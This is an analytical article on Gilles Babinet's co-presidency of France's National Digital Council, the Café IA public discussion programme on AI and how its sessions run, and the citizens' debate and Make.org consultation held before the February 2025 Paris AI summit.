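# Gilles Babinet, France's National Digital Council and the Café IA public discussions on AI

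## The National Digital Council under Babinet's co-presidency, 2021–2025

Gilles Babinet is a French entrepreneur and author who has founded many digital companies and represents France as "Digital Champion" at the European Commission. In 2011 he became the first president of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum, the National Digital Council), which advised the French government on digital questions. He returned in 2021 as co-president with Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, then head of the bank Crédit du Nord. In 2024 President Macron asked the council to organise Café IA, a programme of informal local meetings where people with no technical knowledge can learn about and discuss artificial intelligence (AI). The government replaced the council a year later but kept the programme.

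The CNNum could only publish and persuade, as its opinions were not binding. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2021), the record of a parliamentary hearing on digital sovereignty on 6 May 2021, describes it as an independent consultative commission. The prime minister appointed seventeen members for two years, the presidents of the two chambers of parliament added four parliamentarians, and the council came under the secretary of state for digital affairs. The word "independent" needs some care, since the prime minister chose about four fifths of the members.

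At the same hearing, Mercadal-Delasalles explained that earlier councils had helped companies and the state adopt digital tools quickly. She and Babinet wanted the new one to step back from that work and study how the tools were affecting people, with the help of philosophers, sociologists, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists. She warned the deputies that the council's publications would not directly answer how to regulate platforms, because the state already had experts for that. The council thus chose to give up some of its claim to influence legislation and tried instead to change how people think about technology.

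### Humans and machines at work

In a CNNum review of their first year, the two co-presidents announced an inquiry into humans and machines in the workplace. On 6 December 2022, the council released the resulting dossier, its sixth, titled *Humains & Machines* and subtitled *Quelles interactions au travail ?* ("What interactions at work?"). Justine Cassell, Olga Kokshagina, Dominique Pasquier and Eric Salobir led the dossier, which CNNum also published in a web version.

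The method drew more on sociology than on economics. The CNNum summary examines how workers experience the arrival of a machine, how they make it part of their work, and what happens when it breaks down. It considers both the individual worker facing the machine and the team whose members now deal with each other through it. It also distinguishes situations by what happens to the human body: a video call puts a screen between two people, a virtual world replaces them with avatars, and an exoskeleton attaches a powered frame to the worker. The dossier covers gesture and other non-verbal language first, then robots in factories, and service jobs.

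CNNum's *Humains et machines* (2022) mainly concludes that work changes more than it disappears, and it expresses doubt that any single answer would fit all workplaces. According to the press release, the dossier identifies ten "levers" for giving workers an active part in their relationship with digital tools. The summary extends this to people at every level of the hierarchy.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier, but the machines in the council's summary are robot arms, exoskeletons and videoconferences. The council's point about involving workers remains more relevant than these examples. *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle* (Agnoux, Theuret et al., 2025) includes a chapter by the sociologist Yann Ferguson, scientific director of LaborIA, a French research programme on AI and work. LaborIA found that organisations often introduced AI systems without consulting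 the people who would use them. Some of those workers lost tasks they enjoyed and gained tedious ones, such as preparing data and checking the machine's results. These findings are close to what the council had feared, though LaborIA did not test the council's ten levers.

### The AI Commission and the case for public debate

Babinet had a second and probably more direct route to the government as a member of the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle, the expert group whose report *IA : notre ambition pour la France* reached Macron in March 2024. A week later, on 20 March, he presented its 25 recommendations to Paris councillors. He told them that the first recommendation, to create a popular debate on AI, came from the CNNum. Pénélope Komitès, the deputy mayor who chaired the hearing, described the proposal slightly differently, as a large plan to inform and train residents that would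 include public debates. The Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024) gives the full exchange.

Babinet began his argument for the debate with the fears people had described to him. The council had held about a hundred local discussions on digital life, and he had run three himself while on holiday in the villages of the Drôme and the Vaucluse. People told him they feared for their jobs, their autonomy and the environment, and that they feared an Orwellian relationship with public authorities. He thought their visions of the future were largely fantasy. Explaining how the technology works and what it can do helped people let go of them, he believed, and participants thanked him afterwards.

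That is thin evidence, because it rests on the speaker's own memory of grateful audiences. It also does not address what should happen when someone understands the technology well and still objects to it. But Babinet wanted the exercise to do more than reassure people. He argued that if AI became part of popular culture, the public could steer it away from giant platforms and a small, very rich technical elite.

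Babinet took Finland and Sweden as his model. Both had promoted a free online course, *Elements of AI*, and by his figures 4% of Finns had taken it. A French equivalent that he had helped start at the Institut Montaigne, a think tank, had reached about 0.5% of the population.

The Commission also asked for €5 billion a year of public investment for five years, according to Babinet's interview with Agnoux and colleagues. In Paris, he said he had fought to get pension funds into the report as a long-term source of capital, against colleagues who feared being called hard-hearted free-marketeers.

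### Jobs and productivity

Babinet was blunter about employment than his own council. Cevipof-OFCE's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), the minutes of a seminar held by two Sciences Po research centres on 2 February 2024, reports that he began with the digital "revolution", which had produced no visible productivity gain since the late 1990s. He believed there could be no revolution without such a gain, and asked whether AI could supply it.

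Babinet thought large language models might make industry more efficient. Industrial firms divide production into specialised stages that do not share information, so they lose time and money between stages. Connecting the databases through programming interfaces is slow and difficult, but a large language model can take in large quantities of unsorted data and bridge the gaps. Equipment would then stand idle less often. He estimated that an office is in use about 10% of the time and a car 6%, so a driverless car shared by many subscribers would make far better use of the same capital.

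David Forest, a law lecturer at Paris I, objected that the datasets Babinet wanted to combine fall under different legal regimes, and that firms may not trust each other enough to pool them. A record that traces carbon through a supply chain, for example, could expose business secrets. Babinet had also warned against judging productivity over six months, since the combustion engine took fifty years to spread. The economist Céline Antonin replied that the novelty of AI was the speed of its gains. She had opened the seminar with a study that found a 14% rise within the first month.

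Babinet said in February that studies contradicted one another on who would lose out, and that some pointed to highly qualified people such as specialist lawyers. Seven weeks later in Paris, he sounded surer and nearly reversed his emphasis. He said translators and graphic designers were already suffering in the United States, and that the legal jobs disappearing were mostly those of less qualified people who draft legal opinions. The Paris transcript gives no figures for these claims.

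The sharpest exchange concerned public employees. Émile Meunier, a Green councillor, liked the idea of software that checks building permits so that staff could spend more time with people, but he expected a budget cut to cancel the benefit. Babinet answered that the purpose is to provide the public service and that employment is secondary. He preferred Scandinavian flexicurity to keeping staff in posts that waste their skills. Under flexicurity, people who leave a job receive support and retraining, then take another. He also doubted that public jobs would collapse, because the environmental transition will need so much work. Marek Kurek, a data professional who sat on a Paris council of European residents, objected that a job means independence and that a person who lives only on public funds depends entirely on the state. Kurek's point is fair, but flexicurity, as Babinet described it,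 supports people only until they take another job.

By June 2025, Babinet no longer treated AI's productivity gains as an open question. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2025) records a round table on technology and democracy at which he said that AI would bring unprecedented productivity even if its development stopped that day. He called AI the greatest upheaval civilisation had ever faced and said that France was not prepared at all.

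### Dependence on American technology

Babinet's position changed most on sovereignty. At the 2021 hearing he spoke in a personal capacity, because the council had not yet taken up the subject. He openly disagreed with the data protection authority (the CNIL) and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, over the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health research data, which ran on Microsoft's cloud. He argued that everyone should be able to use the tools of the very large cloud companies, provided that they weigh the risks, including the risk that foreign intelligence services might exploit the data. Mercadal-Delasalles, at the same hearing, was more wary and told the deputies that complete dependence on such suppliers would be short-term thinking.

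In February 2024, Babinet was still wary of sovereignty as a slogan. He said at the Cevipof-OFCE seminar that it was unrealistic to tell Europeans they would manufacture chips again, because seventy years of European industrial plans had produced only one success, Airbus. He thought Europe should specialise instead, perhaps in combining AI with environmental services. Winston Maxwell, a law professor at Télécom Paris, also distrusted grand projects and cited the money France had spent on the telecoms firm Alcatel. But he considered excessive dependence on foreign technology, including semiconductors, one of the dangers a state must guard against.

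At the Assemblée nationale round table on 4 June 2025, the left-wing deputy Sophia Chikirou asked why France kept its most sensitive data, including health records, on American servers within reach of American law. She told the speakers they had missed the central question of who owns the means of production and storage. Babinet replied that the place of storage does not change a platform's algorithms and that he saw no problem there. The next day, in an interview that Agnoux and colleagues published in July, he called a sovereign cloud a major issue and said the state should move its software budgets to open source and forbid certain tools "like those of Microsoft".

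The two statements can just about be reconciled if he had social networks in mind on the 4th and the state's own systems on the 5th, but Chikirou had asked about the state's own systems. His position had clearly changed since 2021, when he defended the big American cloud providers for health data. He now wanted to ban some of their products from government offices. He does not explain in the interview what changed his mind.

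### Regulation

Babinet generally trusted law more than voluntary ethics. He said at the seminar that company ethics committees go only as far as the company's interest allows. Maxwell defended them as a way to make an organisation ask itself questions, but agreed that fundamental rights matter most.

Despite that preference, he criticised European legislation. He thought the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had good foundations, but he blamed it for heavy costs on very small firms and put the loss at one point of EU GDP, a figure for which the minutes give no source. He told the Paris councillors that he had reservations about the EU's AI Act and found its classification of models by number of "tokens" (the fragments of text that a model processes) rather absurd. The Act in fact sets its threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train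 them. Mireille Clapot, a deputy who chaired parliament's commission on digital and postal affairs, defended the Act's tiers of risk at the same hearing. She argued that sector-by-sector rules would need rewriting every time somebody invented a new use.

In 2025 Babinet told the deputies that the European Commission was hesitating to apply penalties of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover for fear of a confrontation with Washington. He said that when regulators fine a large American technology company, its share price rises the same day because investors are relieved that the fine is so small. He asked for far larger fines, and for users to have the right to connect their own recommendation algorithm to a social network, as Bluesky and Mastodon already allow. He also complained that Twitter showed him only far-right political content, and Michel Guiniot of the Rassemblement national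 told him to keep his opinions to himself or stand for election.

### Severe risk

Babinet spoke briefly about catastrophic danger from AI, according to the Ville de Paris transcript. He noted that some experts, the best known being Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had called for a moratorium, and that others found the idea absurd. He counted himself among the optimists but said that it was hard to take a position, and he called the dispute a matter of epistemology, of what anyone can claim to know. He thought it reasonable, until the dispute was settled, to start building regulation and to help as many people as possible understand the technology.

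Kurek rejected the image, saying that as a citizen he could not accept leaving everything open and waiting to see what happened. This was a little unfair to Babinet, who had just asked for regulation. But neither of Babinet's two steps addresses the worry behind the call for a moratorium, that developers might build systems they cannot control. People who understand AI could demand action on that, but only if someone raises the issue with them.

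He did not return to the subject in the 2025 round table or interview, where the dangers are disinformation, Russian interference, predatory platforms and an opaque state. Jacques Priol, a consultant to local authorities who wrote another chapter of the same volume, was more suspicious of the 2023 dispute over a pause. He thought it mainly served the large AI companies, because it kept their product at the centre of attention and justified ever larger investment.

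### Democracy and the "Swiss army"

Babinet opened his statement at the June 2025 round table by admitting that he had been wrong in his long-held belief that the internet would strengthen democracy. He said his doubts dated from events around 2010. He thought AI made the danger to democracy worse because automated accounts were replacing the human operators of earlier propaganda campaigns.

Babinet's basic remedy has stayed the same, but the role he gives citizens in it has changed. In Paris in 2024, he discussed algorithms the French state already uses, such as Parcoursup, which handles university applications, and the family benefits agency's systems. He said people contest these algorithms because they cannot see how they work, and that AI would deepen the mistrust. He proposed a "Swiss army" of ordinary citizens who would govern public algorithms and perhaps design them, an idea inspired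 by Taiwan and its digital minister, Audrey Tang. Kurek disputed the example, pointing to Taiwan's biometric border checks.

By the following year, the army had new duties. Under the plan described on 4 June 2025, its members would decide, on the public's behalf, which online content amounted to foreign interference, because citizens would distrust a government agency that did so. The next day's interview lists five fields: improving the state's digital services, encouraging civility online, countering disinformation, national defence, and reaching people left behind by digital technology. Babinet cited the armed forces' digital reserve, whose members sign up for a fixed number of days, as a working precedent.

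Babinet told the deputies that such citizens' bodies should stay independent of the state, but in the interview he described them as working "in support of the state", halfway between civil servants and citizens. The difference matters because the force would judge what counts as interference in political debate. Laurent Guimier, a journalist at the round table, observed that the press had long stood between institutions and citizens, and he was not sure whether journalists belonged to Babinet's army.

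Babinet told the Assemblée nationale that the recruits would come from Café IA, whose long-term aim was to create this force. He did not explain how people who came to a local discussion to learn about AI would gain the authority to police it.

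## How Café IA began and how a session works

President Macron announced the programme on 21 May 2024 at the Élysée Palace, before technology executives, politicians and EU commissioners. According to *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024), Macron said the CNNum would have €10 million to organise debates and "cafés" on AI throughout France.

The same speech suggests that Macron did not want the debate to reopen his decision that France should join the AI race. He called AI an "existential battle" on which Europe's ability to create wealth would depend. He promised €400 million for AI research and teaching at nine universities and set a target of training 40,000 to 100,000 people a year. The cafés were among the measures to widen citizens' knowledge so that they could keep up with the technology.

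The next day, the French government's *L'IA comme un accélérateur et un différentiateur d'innovation* (2024) put the AI share of France 2030, the state's investment plan, at nearly €2.5 billion. The council's €10 million is about 0.4% of that, or €5 for each of the two million people the programme later aimed to reach. That would cover coffee and a booklet for each person, but not days of expert hearings.

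Digital advisers, publicly supported workers who help residents with digital tools, became the programme's main source of facilitators for the discussions. On 29 May, the minister for digital affairs had proposed working with local authorities to improve these advisers' AI skills, in reply to a question in the Assemblée nationale from Midy (2024), a deputy in Macron's party.

### The earlier debates

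Café IA built on the village discussions that Babinet described to the Paris councillors and on more than a year of debates that the council had held around the country for an earlier report on people's relationship with digital technology. In that report, the Conseil national du numérique described a public that felt it had no real say over technology reaching into the most intimate parts of life, and that badly wanted to discuss it. One heading was "Écouter avant de déployer" ("Listen before deploying"). The council argued that citizens needed to be heard, and also needed resources, shared experience and explanations of how the technology affects them.

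Café IA adopted both parts of that argument, explaining AI to people and giving them a hearing. A good facilitator with a booklet can explain AI to a room, but people only get a hearing if someone with power is listening.

Café IA also took its way of organising from *Itinéraires numériques*, the Conseil national du numérique's 2023 local debate programme. For that programme, the council turned to associations, social centres, museums, local officials, digital advisers, companies and teachers, aiming to connect and support people who were already doing this work. A school or an association can likewise hold a Café IA session without waiting for a team from Paris.

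Café IA also drew on sessions that organisations, including the armed forces ministry, had run for their own staff. The council collected practical advice from people with experience of such discussions. Nicolas Roussel, a computer scientist at the research institute Inria, supplied the most useful list, which appears in the council's *Comment organiser des Cafés IA grand public*.

Roussel advises organisers to take a free online course, then start running sessions and keep repeating them, because facilitators improve their explanations and formats as they go. He tells them to accept small groups, since he thinks a conversation with five people is different from one with a hundred but just as rich. He also advises against imposing their own themes. If the discussion drifts to a neighbouring subject, he suggests letting it, since that is probably what the participants wanted to talk about.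 The organisers also advised spending about thirty euros on refreshments.

Latitudes, an association that runs a game-like workshop called *La Bataille de l'IA* ("The Battle of AI"), gave similar advice, which the Conseil national du numérique also published. It told organisers not to fear long discussions, because AI raises many questions that people need time to talk about. It also wanted facilitators to adapt to participants' requests, which means training the facilitators and keeping the workshops up to date.

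Roussel's most interesting suggestion is to offer two kinds of session. In one, the organisers report what people said. The other is closed, and nothing said there leaves the organisation, so participants can ask anything without fear of judgement. This makes good sense in a workplace, where an employee may not want a manager to know that they use ChatGPT, or that they do not understand it. But it also means that people outside the organisation will not hear what may well be the most candid opinions.

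The programme's stated aims were to learn what people hope for and fear from AI, to share teaching materials, and to give people the means to act. The second is the easiest to check, because the materials exist. The third is vague about the kind of action intended. Helping people choose a chatbot, question an employer or lobby a deputy would each require a different session.

### A session in practice

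The Mallette IA, a facilitation kit for people who run a Café IA, contains a booklet and activities and suits groups of 4 to 10. In early 2026 ANCT, the state agency that runs the digital adviser scheme, opened pre-orders for a printed version, with delivery in March. Coordinators had priority, followed by advisers who had taken a course on running a café, then any other interested adviser or digital support worker.

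Hosts adapt the format to their audience. *Organiser un Café IA en milieu scolaire*, by Caroline Dujardin, gives a sample session for schools and refers readers to the kit for more material. Dujardin is the AI lead and a communications officer at the agriculture ministry's regional office in Brittany. She traces the café to science and philosophy cafés, where people discuss those subjects informally, and describes it as one topic, a few resources and a lot of conversation, lasting 45 to 90 minutes.

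To prepare a session, the organiser gets the head teacher's agreement and chooses an angle. Pupils might discuss how they use AI, perhaps with their parents; parents might ask about the tools used in class; teachers might compare their practices. The organiser then arranges the chairs in a circle or a U, provides a snack if possible, and chooses a game, an experiment, a writing exercise or a debate as the activity.

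Dujardin's sample topic is assessment in the age of ChatGPT. It runs as follows:

| Step | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 5 to 10 minutes | The facilitator explains that the aims are listening, debate and critical thinking, announces the topic, and asks whether teachers can still set homework |
| Quick poll | 5 minutes | Participants answer two questions with raised hands, coloured cards or an online vote, or by standing along a line |
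| Writing | 15 minutes | Each person fills in two sticky notes |
| Sorting and discussion | No set time | The group arranges the notes by theme and looks for points to discuss and things to do |

The timed steps take 25 to 30 minutes, which leaves at least 15 minutes for the last step in a short session and about an hour in a long one.

The session centres on the writing exercise, which requires two sticky notes per person, pens, and a wall or board. On the first note, each participant writes a problem that AI creates for assessment. On the second, they write a possible solution or adaptation. A pupil might write that a teacher can no longer tell who wrote an essay, and suggest that pupils write essays in class or defend them aloud. Another might complain that classmates who pay for a better chatbot get better marks, and propose that the school give everyone the same one.

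The participants then put the notes on the wall and group them by main idea. If eight of twenty notes concern cheating and two concern unequal access, everyone can see that cheating is the more common concern. The group can then discuss whether homework is worth keeping if nobody can verify it, for example, or whether using AI to check a draft counts as cheating. The aim is to move from a general worry about ChatGPT to something the school could change.

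This exercise is sensible because everybody writes before the most confident people start talking, and the second note stops the session from becoming a list of complaints. The kit keeps groups small because ten people can read and sort their twenty notes in a few minutes, while a class of thirty would have sixty.

The quick poll is less convincing. One question is whether participants have used AI to correct or create homework. A pupil who raises a hand in front of a teacher may be admitting to cheating, so the poll could easily undercount this use. The online vote Dujardin offers as an alternative would help if it were anonymous, and Roussel's closed doors would help too.

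The facilitator keeps time, draws people out and helps them sort what they have written. Neither the facilitator nor anyone else has to be an expert. However, Dujardin wants the topic fixed beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with Roussel's advice not to impose one. A facilitator could open with homework and follow the group if it cared more about deepfakes, but the sticky notes would then be of little use.

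The Académie de Paris, the state education authority for the capital, has a more structured version for school staff. It begins with a short video explaining what a Café IA is, followed by fifteen minutes of extracts from talks. The staff then discuss what AI means for education, spend ten minutes on the education ministry's framework for its use, and consider how their school's charter on digital tools should change. At the end they work out what they need, list people who can help, plan training and get access to the kit's resources.

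Neither Dujardin's guide nor Roussel's list mentions loss of control over AI systems or their use to cause a catastrophe. Roussel's open format would let a participant bring up either subject. But a facilitator who had prepared to discuss homework might have little to say about it, and a participant who had never heard of the dispute among experts could not raise it.

### Cafés and citizens' assemblies

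Organisers of a citizens' assembly draw its members by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population. The members hear from experts with different views, deliberate over several sessions, and write recommendations for a public authority. By contrast, anyone can come to an open café, nobody has to agree on anything, and people may spend only an hour on AI in total.

Two examples from the months before Macron's announcement show what the more formal methods produce. *Quelle place pour le citoyen dans la gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), the think tank Renaissance Numérique's summary of a round table held that October, describes a citizens' convention in Montpellier that delivered its opinion in March 2024. The opinion set out eight imperatives, including that AI should be useful, that its environmental impact should be controlled, and that there should be neutral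 and independent checks. Another, "garantir la maîtrise des IA en autonomie", may refer to keeping control of autonomous systems, though it could also mean people's command of the tools. In the first half of 2024, the Belgian government invited 60 citizens to a panel on what they expected from the EU on AI, and sent their nine messages to the European institutions.

Some of these conclusions are bland. Hardly any politician would object to the demand that AI be useful, and Brussels may not have acted on the messages sent there. Still, a resident of Montpellier can take the eight imperatives to the city council and ask what it has done about each, while someone who attended a café has no equivalent document.

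A café can leave a record, but the organisers' advice gives no reliable way to pass it on. Roussel allows for sessions that report back but doesn't say to whom, and Dujardin's session ends with ideas on a wall. The council published a report from the citizens' morning it held in February 2025 at the CESE, France's constitutional assembly of organised civil society, but that was a single national event. Notes from ordinary sessions would be hard to combine even if every facilitator sent them in, because groups that choose their own subjects do not answer the same questions.

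The organisers nonetheless make a good case for informality. Many people would never volunteer for a long deliberation about AI, or would assume they knew too little to contribute. A conversation over coffee, in a place they already visit, requires much less of them. It is also cheap enough to repeat in thousands of places, and it can address a particular group's concerns, such as a new tool at work, that a national assembly might never discuss.

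The objection is that discussions with no link to decisions change little and may do some harm. The three speakers at the Renaissance Numérique round table all warned that governments can hold consultations to show good will and then ignore the results. Céline Colucci, who heads Les Interconnectés, a network of local authorities, said too many such exercises had been publicity, and that this fed public distrust. A one-hour session with sticky notes will mostly produce opinions, whereas Jeanne Perreul of Missions Publiques, the agency that worked on the Belgian panel, said her organisation looks for more than opinion: an informed view to guide decision-makers.

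Café IA doesn't need a channel to ministers to work as popular education, because the invitation offered participants only a better understanding of AI. But the council had also written that the citizens' voice must be heard, and Babinet hoped that an informed public could steer AI away from the giant platforms. Both aims require the public to have influence, which the format does little to provide.

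Assemblies also have weaknesses. Giulia Cibrario, a policy analyst at the OECD, told the same round table that current participation schemes are not really representative. Open cafés are unlikely to be more representative, since people choose whether to come. All the speakers saw a shortage of staff and money as a major obstacle, with transcription and report-writing taking a lot of time. That work would be even harder for a digital adviser running a café between other appointments. Software can now do much of it, but recording the conversation would take away the privacy that Roussel thought some participants needed.

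Colucci's network and two associations of local authorities called for local consultations on AI before any general deployment, and about 30 authorities had joined by October 2024, including Rennes, Nantes and Montpellier. The authorities use a common method, pool their results to draw up political proposals, and sign a charter that clearly commits them on what will happen to the participants' work. The Paris scenario is similar on a small scale, because a school can rewrite its charter after the staff have discussed it. A café held by a town hall or an employer could work the same way if the host named a decision it could still change and later told participants what it had decided.

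## The citizens' morning before the Paris summit, February 2025

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the CNNum and the CESE held a morning of public debate in the CESE's main chamber, called "IA : la voie citoyenne" ("AI: the citizens' path"). The title is a pun, since *voie* (path) sounds the same as *voix* (voice). Jean Cattan, the council's secretary general, presented the event as a continuation of the Café IA sessions, this time with a minister present.

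According to *IA : la voie citoyenne* (2025), the account the Conseil national du numérique published afterwards, the organisers wanted to widen the summit to include citizens' views and to ask what place citizens should have in the development of technology. Everyone spoke from the floor on an equal footing, with no panel of experts, although the organisers had asked some people in advance to testify.

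Cattan hoped to hear from people who usually go unheard, but most of the speakers represented an association, a union, a company or a public body. No benefit claimant or warehouse worker appears in the published account. David Gaborieau, a sociologist who studies warehouse workers, told the audience that highly qualified people dominate discussion of new technology and were very well represented in the room.

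Cattan spoke for the council at the opening and the close and co-chaired the first debate. His deputy, Joséphine Corcoral, co-chaired the second. Neither the council's account nor the programme in the CESE's *IA : la voie citoyenne* (2025) mentions Babinet. He had no announced role, but he may have been in the audience, since the council's account is not a complete transcript.

### Automated decisions in public services

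Didier Minot gave the most detailed testimony on public administration. He is president of Changer de Cap, an association that helps people claim their rights. In 2022 the association asked its contacts about their problems with public services, particularly the CAF, the local offices that pay family and housing benefits. It expected about ten replies and received what Minot called an avalanche of cries for help.

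He explained how claimants can lose their income without having done anything wrong. Every three months, they describe their situation on a standard form that has no room for unusual cases. The system pays them automatically if nothing has changed, but if a single piece of data is missing, it sends an automatic letter and suspends the payments, sometimes including family allowances. An official should examine the file within 48 hours, but because of staff cuts this can take weeks or months, leaving the claimant without money or an explanation.

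Because the replies came from the association's own contacts, they show that such suspensions happen but not how often. Minot complained that nobody was measuring the harm. He also cited Inria researchers who had found large gaps between the benefit software and the law it is supposed to apply. He said press coverage had not moved the government, so in October 2024 fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État to strike down the algorithm that gives claimants a risk score and selects some for checks.

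Most of this is ordinary automation, but Minot warned that AI would repeat the same abuses if the state used it on the same principles. Soizic Pénicaud and Estelle Hary, of the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, showed how hard it would be for the public to notice such abuses. Their group had inventoried 72 algorithms used in French administration. Public bodies had published an internal evaluation for only 4% of them and a budget for three.

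Gabrielle du Boucher, who works for the Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsman, said some social security bodies could no longer explain their decisions. The ombudsman wanted people to have a right to an explanation whenever a machine plays any part in a decision about them, whereas the EU's AI Act grants one only for high-risk systems.

Two speakers thought the criticism of algorithms was misplaced. Thomas Fournaise, a data scientist from Nantes, recalled that in 1998 pupils applied to schools on paper and had no way of knowing why a school rejected them. Didier Coeurnelle, a Belgian social security lawyer, said computers make it easier to give people what they are entitled to. Both points are reasonable, and neither really contradicts Minot. In his account, claimants are hurt by the decision to stop a payment before anyone has looked at the file, and officials could reverse that without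 giving up the software.

Coeurnelle also belongs to Pause IA, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. He was surprised and disappointed that nobody had mentioned existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. He said specialists put the chance of a fatal outcome at 10%. Marianne Tordeux Bitker, the CESE member who co-chaired the debate, replied that the CESE had discussed a moratorium but dropped the idea for lack of consensus. The published account contains nothing more on the subject.

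### AI at work

The second debate began with Damien Robinet and Linda Sehili, of the union Solidaires Finances Publiques, who described software that combines the tax authority's data and sends local officials lists of companies and individuals to check. Officials used to choose these cases themselves, using what they knew of the area. The system cost €34.5 million. In 2022 it helped to launch 52% of company audits but accounted for only 13.6% of the sums demanded. The administration counted a productivity gain of 500 jobs, a quarter of the staff who select cases.

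Those figures look bad, but they don't prove that the software selects cases badly, since it may find many small ones while officials keep the large ones. The union also cites an internal survey in which 85% of respondents said AI did not free them for more interesting tasks.

Christophe Moreau, a delegate of the union FSU Emploi at France Travail, the public employment service, gave a similar account. Advisers can in theory choose whether to use AI, but he called this a false choice because staff cuts have put their targets out of reach and left them no time to work without it. Simple cases used to give advisers a rest and free some time for difficult ones, and they lose both when generative AI answers the simple cases. Another tool matches candidates with vacancies, which Moreau said had been the core of the job. Management had also refused the union a seat on the service's AI ethics committee.

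Moreau gave no figures for these effects, and his is one union's account. But it fits what the LaborIA researchers found in other workplaces.

The strongest rejection came from Margot Nguyen Béraud, a literary translator and member of the collective En chair et en os ("In flesh and blood"). Publishers, newspapers and universities increasingly ask translators to do "post-editing", which means correcting a machine translation. Citing surveys she did not name, she said this work pays 30 to 50% below normal rates. In her view the machine's text is always faulty and standardised, and AI is "perfectly useless" to translators. The collective also opposes training AI on translators' work, even if the translators are paid.

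The pay figure alone does not show how much translators lose per hour. A translator paid 40% less per page would have to finish about two thirds more pages in the same time to earn the same amount. Nguyen Béraud said that post-editing shortens deadlines, but her objection would still apply if hourly pay were equal, because she thinks post-editing replaces the skilled part of the job with quality control.

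Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, had opened the morning with a very different argument. She said France could not lead in AI unless French people used it, and they would not adopt a technology that caused worry, fear and social division. Adoption therefore required trust, and the government had to guarantee a space for dialogue. She also called AI a democratic and even political question.

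This is a good argument for listening to people who might accept AI on better terms. It offers little to the translators, who do not want AI in their trade at all. If the purpose of dialogue is adoption, it is unclear what the government should do when people take part and still refuse AI.

Other speakers thought workers could gain. Alice Drahon cited LaborIA's research to argue that generative AI could help people learn faster and reach better jobs, although she feared that the most specialised skills would disappear, as they had in the textile industry. Laurence Matthys, of the union CFE-CGC, presented DIAL-IA, a tool four unions developed to help employers and staff discuss AI systems. Christophe Gauthier, of the think tank Le Plus Important, said nobody was forced to choose AI that reduces workers' abilities. All three said the gains would depend on how employers introduce the technology,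 and none gave a figure for them.

Eric Delisle of the CNIL, the data protection authority, gave the example of a €32 million fine. The CNIL imposed it on Amazon's French logistics company in December 2023 because the company's scanners tracked warehouse workers' speed and pauses too closely. Caroline Jeanmaire, of the AI governance organisation The Future Society, cited Volkswagen's voluntary promise not to lay anyone off because of AI. This looked like weaker protection, since the council noted in a footnote to her remarks that Volkswagen had abandoned its job guarantee in September 2024.

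### The Make.org consultation

Jeanmaire presented results from a consultation that had reached far more people than the morning event could. Make.org, which runs online consultations, organised it with the CNNum, The Future Society, Sciences Po and the AI & Society Institute of the École normale supérieure. Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports 11,661 participants and 121,325 votes between 16 September and 4 November 2024, about ten votes each.

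Participants could submit a proposal answering the question in the title. They could also vote for or against other people's proposals, or register a neutral vote. Make.org accepted 502 of the 575 proposals. It placed a proposal in the "consensus zone" if more than 60% of votes were in favour, and in the "controversy zone" if support was below 60% and more than 15% were against. It then applied stricter thresholds to select the clearest cases and grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones.

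In the online results, also titled *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), the top idea was to monitor AI's expansion and define its role in society, with 86% agreement. Under this idea, participants proposed keeping AI under human control, to prevent abuse and a possible loss of control, and keeping it out of human decision-making. Axel Dauchez, the president of Make.org, told the CESE audience that most participants accepted AI as an aid to decisions but not as a substitute for the person deciding. Although loss of control was part of the public's most popular demand, nobody at the CESE raised the risk of catastrophe until a member of Pause IA did.

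The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts. Constance Bommelaer de Leusse, who presented the results at the CESE, said citizens and experts agreed on most of their hopes and solutions. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* lists international governance, AI education, limits on environmental damage and uses such as healthcare among the points of agreement. The experts were more specific, asking for a public report card on companies' commitments, clear thresholds for oversight and mandatory efficiency standards. Agreement is easier on broad goals that few people would oppose, such as harmonising ethics and global governance, which 85% of votes supported.

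The disputed proposals are more revealing:

| Proposal | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI, because of its harmful uses | 49% | 39% |
| Ban AI outright | 44% | 38% |
| Use AI to simplify all administrative procedures | 43% | 43% |
| Use AI to cut costs in some administrations | 40% | 44% |

Make.org correctly classed both proposals to end the use of AI as controversial, but each had more supporters than opponents. Dauchez's statement that citizens were fairly favourable to AI in public services also seems overstated, since they were evenly split on administrative procedures.

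These percentages describe the people who chose to vote, not the whole population. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and make up 29%. Younger workers, who will work with AI the longest, were therefore underrepresented.

### What reached the summit

Pierre Jannin, a Rennes city councillor, told the CESE audience that authorities that consult citizens must also account for what they do with the recommendations. Make.org had promised to submit its results to the summit's working groups, and they appear to have reached the summit's programme. Renaissance Numérique (2025) describes an official side event on 11 February, "Global AI Governance: Empowering Civil Society", which built on the consultation's findings, although side events do not draft the summit's declaration.

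The morning at the CESE came too late to shape the summit's statement. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all member states' delegations had voted to endorse the statement by 19:09 on 6 February, about fourteen hours before the CESE debate began. The version in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sent to delegations on 7 February, differed only by a minor change to the title.

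The consultation ended early enough to have had some influence on the summit statement, which covers several of the same subjects. *AI Action Summit calls for human centric approach* (B360, 2025) lists the future of work, sustainability and international governance among the statement's priorities. But governments had their own reasons to discuss these subjects, so the overlap does not show that the citizens influenced the statement. Business Standard (2025) reports that it calls for a "human-centric" approach, which is much weaker than the citizens' demand that a human make the final decision. Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, along with the European Union and the African Union, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

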